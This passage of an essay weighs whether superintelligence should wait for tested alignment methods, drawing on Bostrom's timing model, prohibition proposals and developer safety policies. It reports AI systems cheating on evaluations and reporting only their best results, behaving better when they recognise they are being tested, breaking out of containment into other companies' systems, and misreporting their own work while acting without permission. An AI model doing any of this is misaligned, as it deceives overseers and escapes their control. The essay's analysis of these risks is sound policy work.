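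Dabigatran illustrates his point well. A bleeding patient whom doctors cannot save is easy to picture, and her family may sue. But if the drug had arrived five years later, nobody could have identified the patients who had strokes because of the delay. A regulator who considered only the missing antidote would have thought delay was the safe choice.

The philosopher Daniel Steel offered the most convincing reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that anyone who applies the principle must first set a standard for how serious a harm has to be and how good the evidence for it, then apply the same standard to the precaution. If the precaution would cause a harm that meets the standard, that version of the principle cannot support it. The harms of delay therefore count. Used this way, the principle would not support withholding dabigatran, because the trial had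 measured the strokes that delay would cause. It does support restraint on mirror bacteria, because there is some evidence that they could be catastrophic and no comparable evidence that doing without them would be.

Sunstein himself accepted a special rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider the downsides of avoiding them. Steel's reply therefore answers the charge of paralysis, but it leaves some cases undecided. When both going ahead and waiting could kill many people, as with nuclear power and coal in the 1970s, no consistent version of the principle can treat either choice as simply the cautious one.

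## Should advanced AI wait for tested safety methods?

Advanced AI may be another case in which both going ahead and waiting could kill a great many people. Several companies are working towards superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost every kind of intellectual work. It might cure diseases that doctors cannot yet treat. But if it pursued aims its developers never intended, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. The hoped-for remedy is alignment, making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

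Developers keep building more capable systems while admitting that alignment is unfinished. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore contains the danger, much as a cask contains spent nuclear fuel, by training its most capable models in computer systems cut off from the live internet and monitoring what they do.

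The danger may also be growing faster. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, invited METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, to examine its internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Much of the speedup seemed to come from AI itself.

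Some developers hope that AI will speed up alignment too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether language models could help to align themselves. Nuclear waste is a different case, because nobody expected nuclear technology itself to help design a repository for spent fuel.

### What AI has done for alignment so far

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported a test of this idea on ten known failures, such as deceiving users, flattering them and leaking private information. Working on one failure at a time, Claude searched the published research, proposed a training method, trained a "student" model, tested the result and tried again.

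The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the student's original score on public safety tests and a perfect score. A student that started at 40 out of 100 and rose to 91 would have closed 85 per cent of the gap. They rejected methods that damaged the student's general abilities, and did not let Claude copy its own alignment into the student.

Claude closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. Its best methods also worked on safety tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, it closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. The best human proposal came much closer to Claude's best. The comparison also favoured Claude, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude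 made more than 150 attempts in one run.

A further experiment came closer to testing the larger hope that a weaker AI system could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. It tried over 50 methods in 60 hours, and the best closed 65 per cent of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had aligned in its usual way, scored 72 per cent. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic could judge it partly because it had the finished Opus 4.8 for comparison, and whoever tries to align the first superintelligence will have no such finished model.

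Chen, Wen and Kirchner explained in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the full report of the study, that they could measure success because public tests already existed for these failures. Some failures may be too rare or too new to have a test. Anthropic also acknowledged that the methods might have damaged abilities it did not measure. It had not checked whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers train their most capable models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for succeeding at a task.

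Some of the automated researchers also tried to cheat. A monitor, itself a Claude model, read about 1,600 records of their work and found attempts in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In earlier work, Claude had obtained test answers it was not supposed to have and reported only its best results. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because this model's intentions usually still appeared in its written reasoning, but warned that future models' intentions might not.

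OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If so, anyone who expects AI to finish the remedy faces a problem, because the automated researchers with the most to contribute will also be the hardest to check.

Automated alignment has reached roughly the pilot-plant stage described earlier for failures that researchers can already measure, but for superintelligence it has, at best, been shown to work in principle.

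### The case for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports it (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and the world's two most cited scientists, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

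The prohibition would leave most present uses of AI alone. The institute said that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems.

The consensus condition comes close to requiring a tested remedy, but scientists could agree that a method will work before anyone has shown it working, or go on disagreeing after a successful test. The public support condition requires more than a tested remedy, because it would keep the prohibition in place if the public still did not want superintelligence, even if the remedy worked perfectly. This partly answers the objection that nobody has asked the people at risk. The Statement does not specify who would decide when either condition is met.

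Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, longtime AI risk researchers, want a stricter ban. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and correcting the fault. Alignment researchers can do this only with systems too weak to overpower humanity. Sooner or later they would have to rely on their methods with a system that could overpower humanity, and if the methods failed, nobody would survive to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often cannot repair in flight.

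If they are right, a method's success with weaker models is little evidence that it will work with stronger ones. A method might work because a model cannot yet deceive its monitors or escape from its computers, and stop working once the model can. The August study tested methods on larger models, but none of them was capable enough to do either.

The most persuasive reply is that there may be no single line to cross. If capabilities grow in small steps, each new system will resemble the one before it, and developers can learn from failures that are serious but survivable. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then rebuilt its internal research systems and extended its monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the agents got out despite the precautions, and that after an escape by a more capable system,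 nobody might be able to rebuild. The incident is evidence that developers can learn from an escape but cannot yet reliably prevent one.

The testing objection is also especially strong against a prohibition, since nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence without building one. Scientists might reach a consensus through theory and experiments on weaker systems, but if they could not, the ban would be permanent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) writes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

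### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Bostrom thinks that delay could itself be deadly. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that an aligned superintelligence could rapidly develop cures for disease and ageing. He compares the decision about whether to develop it to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during a dangerous operation but will die soon without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which resembles Shue's revolver.

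His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If success brought only 20 extra years, the same sum would give a limit of 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 per cent.

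At 97 per cent, life expectancy is equal either way. Most people would refuse to stake their remaining years on a coin toss, even for a chance to double them. Bostrom allows for this by assuming moderate risk aversion. Applying the same aversion to the simple comparison lowers the limit only to about 93 per cent, because the possible gain is so large.

The acceptable risk also depends on how many people benefit. Suppose superintelligence works but only one person in a hundred gets the new medicine, while the other 99 still have 40 years to live. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then about 54 years, and the limit on acceptable risk falls to about 25 per cent, although any risk would leave those 99 people worse off.

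Bostrom then asks how long people should wait for alignment to improve. On his simplest figures, about one person in forty dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is r, his assumptions imply that waiting is worthwhile as long as that risk falls each year by more than

m₀(1 − r) − m₁,

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, here 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, here 1/1,400. At a risk of 20 per cent, another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. At 5 per cent, it would have to remove nearly half of the remaining risk. If alignment research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, people do not need to wait long. His longest delays come from progress somewhere in between.

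He would put most of any delay after developers have built a highly capable system but before they deploy it widely. They could then study the real system instead of weaker ones, and he expects this to bring a "safety windfall" in the first weeks or months. For many of the risks he considers, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

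### Whose operation is it?

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so anyone who gives weight to those lives has a reason to wait much longer for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom notes that his own 2003 work supports very long delays on that view, if they reduce the risk of extinction.

In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it as general support for going faster. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people is only one of the views he takes seriously, and that he would not endorse it all things considered. He wanted to find out what it implies as one part of a wider view. In Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead*, a 58-year-old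 writer who fears that AI will kill him before he is 65 called the acceleration he found in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. The prospect of longer life therefore does not persuade all existing people to support acceleration.

The surgery comparison answers one objection to the revolver comparison, since the people at risk could share in the benefits. But a heart patient decides for himself, and most people have had no say over superintelligence. People's interests also differ. Bostrom points out that someone old or very ill has more reason to want an early launch than someone young and healthy. The launch couldn't be timed to suit each person, as surgery can, because it would happen for everyone at once.

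Bostrom accepts that people could wait longer for alignment if less powerful AI or ordinary medical research could greatly slow ageing. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. His argument for haste is strongest if nothing but superintelligence will save most people now alive. No one has tested that premise or his assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing.

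### Learning by building

People who favour going ahead often say that developers learn to make AI safe by building it. Bostrom's safety windfall is a version of this claim, and OpenAI's practice gives it some support. The company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sealed systems, so that engineers can find and close the gaps. They would learn less from a weak model, which would miss gaps that a stronger one might find.

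However, testing a powerful model can itself cause harm. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases in 2026 in which models from large developers broke into other organisations' computers, some during security tests. A model being tested for its ability to break into computers already has that dangerous ability, whereas a failed test of Curtiss's weakened bacteria meant only that a sickly laboratory strain had survived.

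A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI now wants developers to track how often this happens and to stop training if the rate passes a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Tests of a treatment for chemical waste don't have this problem, because the waste reacts the same way whether or not it is being tested.

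Bostrom models safety tests that a system passes with a probability equal to its chance of being safe. A system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe therefore passes four times out of five, and the test usually cannot distinguish it from one with a 10 per cent risk. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot show that a system is safe enough. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to wait when the results are bad.

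These difficulties limit what learning by building can justify. A sensible threshold would allow experiments on systems that cannot do grave harm. But anyone who wants to build a far more capable system to study it has to show first that the containment will hold, and that requires a containment method that has already been tested.

### If rivals will not wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote in November 2026 that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. So if one company waited five years for a tested method, others would probably go ahead without waiting.

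The argument for going first assumes that a careful developer can reduce the danger from a careless one. Suppose a careful company's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If the careful company goes first and the rival then gives up, the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent. If the rival builds its system anyway, and the two risks are independent, the total rises to 28 per cent. Going first helps only if it stops the rival, leads the rival to build more safely, or provides protection against the rival's system.

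Each developer can also regard itself as the careful one. If all of them reason this way, none waits, and each can point to the others as the reason. The usual solution is a rule that binds everyone, which supporters of a prohibition also want. The rivalry argument is a much better objection to one company stopping alone than to an enforceable treaty. It is uncertain whether countries could enforce one, since they would have to detect secret projects and trust one another's inspections.

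Companies have shown that they can delay for a while without such a rule. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence about what a long delay would cost. These pauses were short compared with the lead Amodei described, so they do not show that any company would stop for years.

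### What the rules require

The large developers' first policies contained a conditional threshold. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the idea: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have specified protections in place, and will delay if they are not ready. For example, a company might promise that a model able to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would not give that help to ordinary users. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies set conditions for halting development as well as release.

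Later rules and proposals have moved in different directions:

| Rule or proposal | What someone has to show | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Plans and reports on risk, with no general duty to pause | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | A reasoned case that a training run is safe enough | OpenAI's senior leaders |
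| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Sufficient protections before each new level of capability | Left open |
| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Safety that keeps pace with capability | Government agencies or licensed testers |

Anthropic's February policy is the furthest from requiring a tested remedy before development continues. The company had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate protections. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Making a pause depend partly on competitors follows from the rivalry argument, but it removes the commitment to pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks. The November delay shows that Anthropic may still choose to do more than its policy requires.

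In its guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

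A safety case for one training run can rely on sealed computers and good monitoring. It doesn't have to show that anyone can align a superintelligence, just as Swedish reactor owners could load fuel before anyone had built a repository for the spent fuel. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI said it also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and before it moved from internal use to public release.

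*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone outside the training team must write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case for a training run, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the documents, and auditors must have enough access to check them. These rules give doubters inside OpenAI real power, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model.

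In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in its tests, but hoped to train later models from the same base. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more often dishonest than its predecessor about what it had or had not done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

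This decision concerned one product with known faults. OpenAI compared the product with GPT-6 Astra, a model already in use, and did not ask whether its own methods would work on a superintelligence. The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of a failed alignment test. No outside body forced OpenAI to do so, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

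OpenAI's 30 November proposal comes closest in wording to a tested-remedy threshold. It would require developers to demonstrate sufficient protections before passing each of a series of capability levels. The first test would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Passing it would show only that someone is likely to notice dangerous behaviour, and monitoring alone would not prevent or undo the harm. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, from eight days before the proposal.

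OpenAI wants to set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

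Amodei wants a law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban a model that proved too dangerous. Congress would still have to decide what counts as a matching improvement. If a higher score on existing tests were enough, a company could comply without having a safety method that works on the next model.

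### Where waste and carcinogens are poor guides

The history of nuclear waste supports one part of the case for caution. American regulators kept licensing reactors because they expected a permanent repository for the waste, and an AI developer who expects alignment methods to be ready in time is making the same kind of forecast. The distinction between existing and new hazards also applies to AI. Nobody can recall every copy of a model that people have already downloaded, so it makes sense to build defences against its misuse, but this doesn't justify releasing a more dangerous model.

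Nuclear power could tolerate a late remedy for its waste because casks stored spent fuel well in the meantime. A model that stays on its developer's computers is a little like fuel in a cask, but its containment has to resist an intelligent system that may look for a way out. It also has to keep thieves from copying the model, which would take only network access and storage, whereas stealing spent fuel takes heavy shielding and a lorry. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, which suggests that the effort was serious and that there was a lot to fix.

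Alignment methods could do better on nearly every test and still miss the one failure that leads to a catastrophe, just as cancer medicine improved greatly but did little for most people with mesothelioma. Regulators dealt with carcinogens mainly by limiting exposure, and OpenAI's capability levels would work in a similar way. But nobody can say at what perplexity a model becomes able to escape human control, whereas toxicologists can estimate how many tumours a given dose of a carcinogen will cause.

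The comparison with asbestos fails most clearly on how quickly and widely the harm could spread. Asbestos killed people one by one over decades, and doctors could study the first patients while trying to help later ones. A superintelligence that escaped control might kill everyone before anyone found a remedy, or it might never cause such harm. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain with present methods, while Amodei believes people can build AI safely and says he would stop if he changed his mind. Bostrom runs his models with starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent, and his advice ranges from launching at once to never launching.
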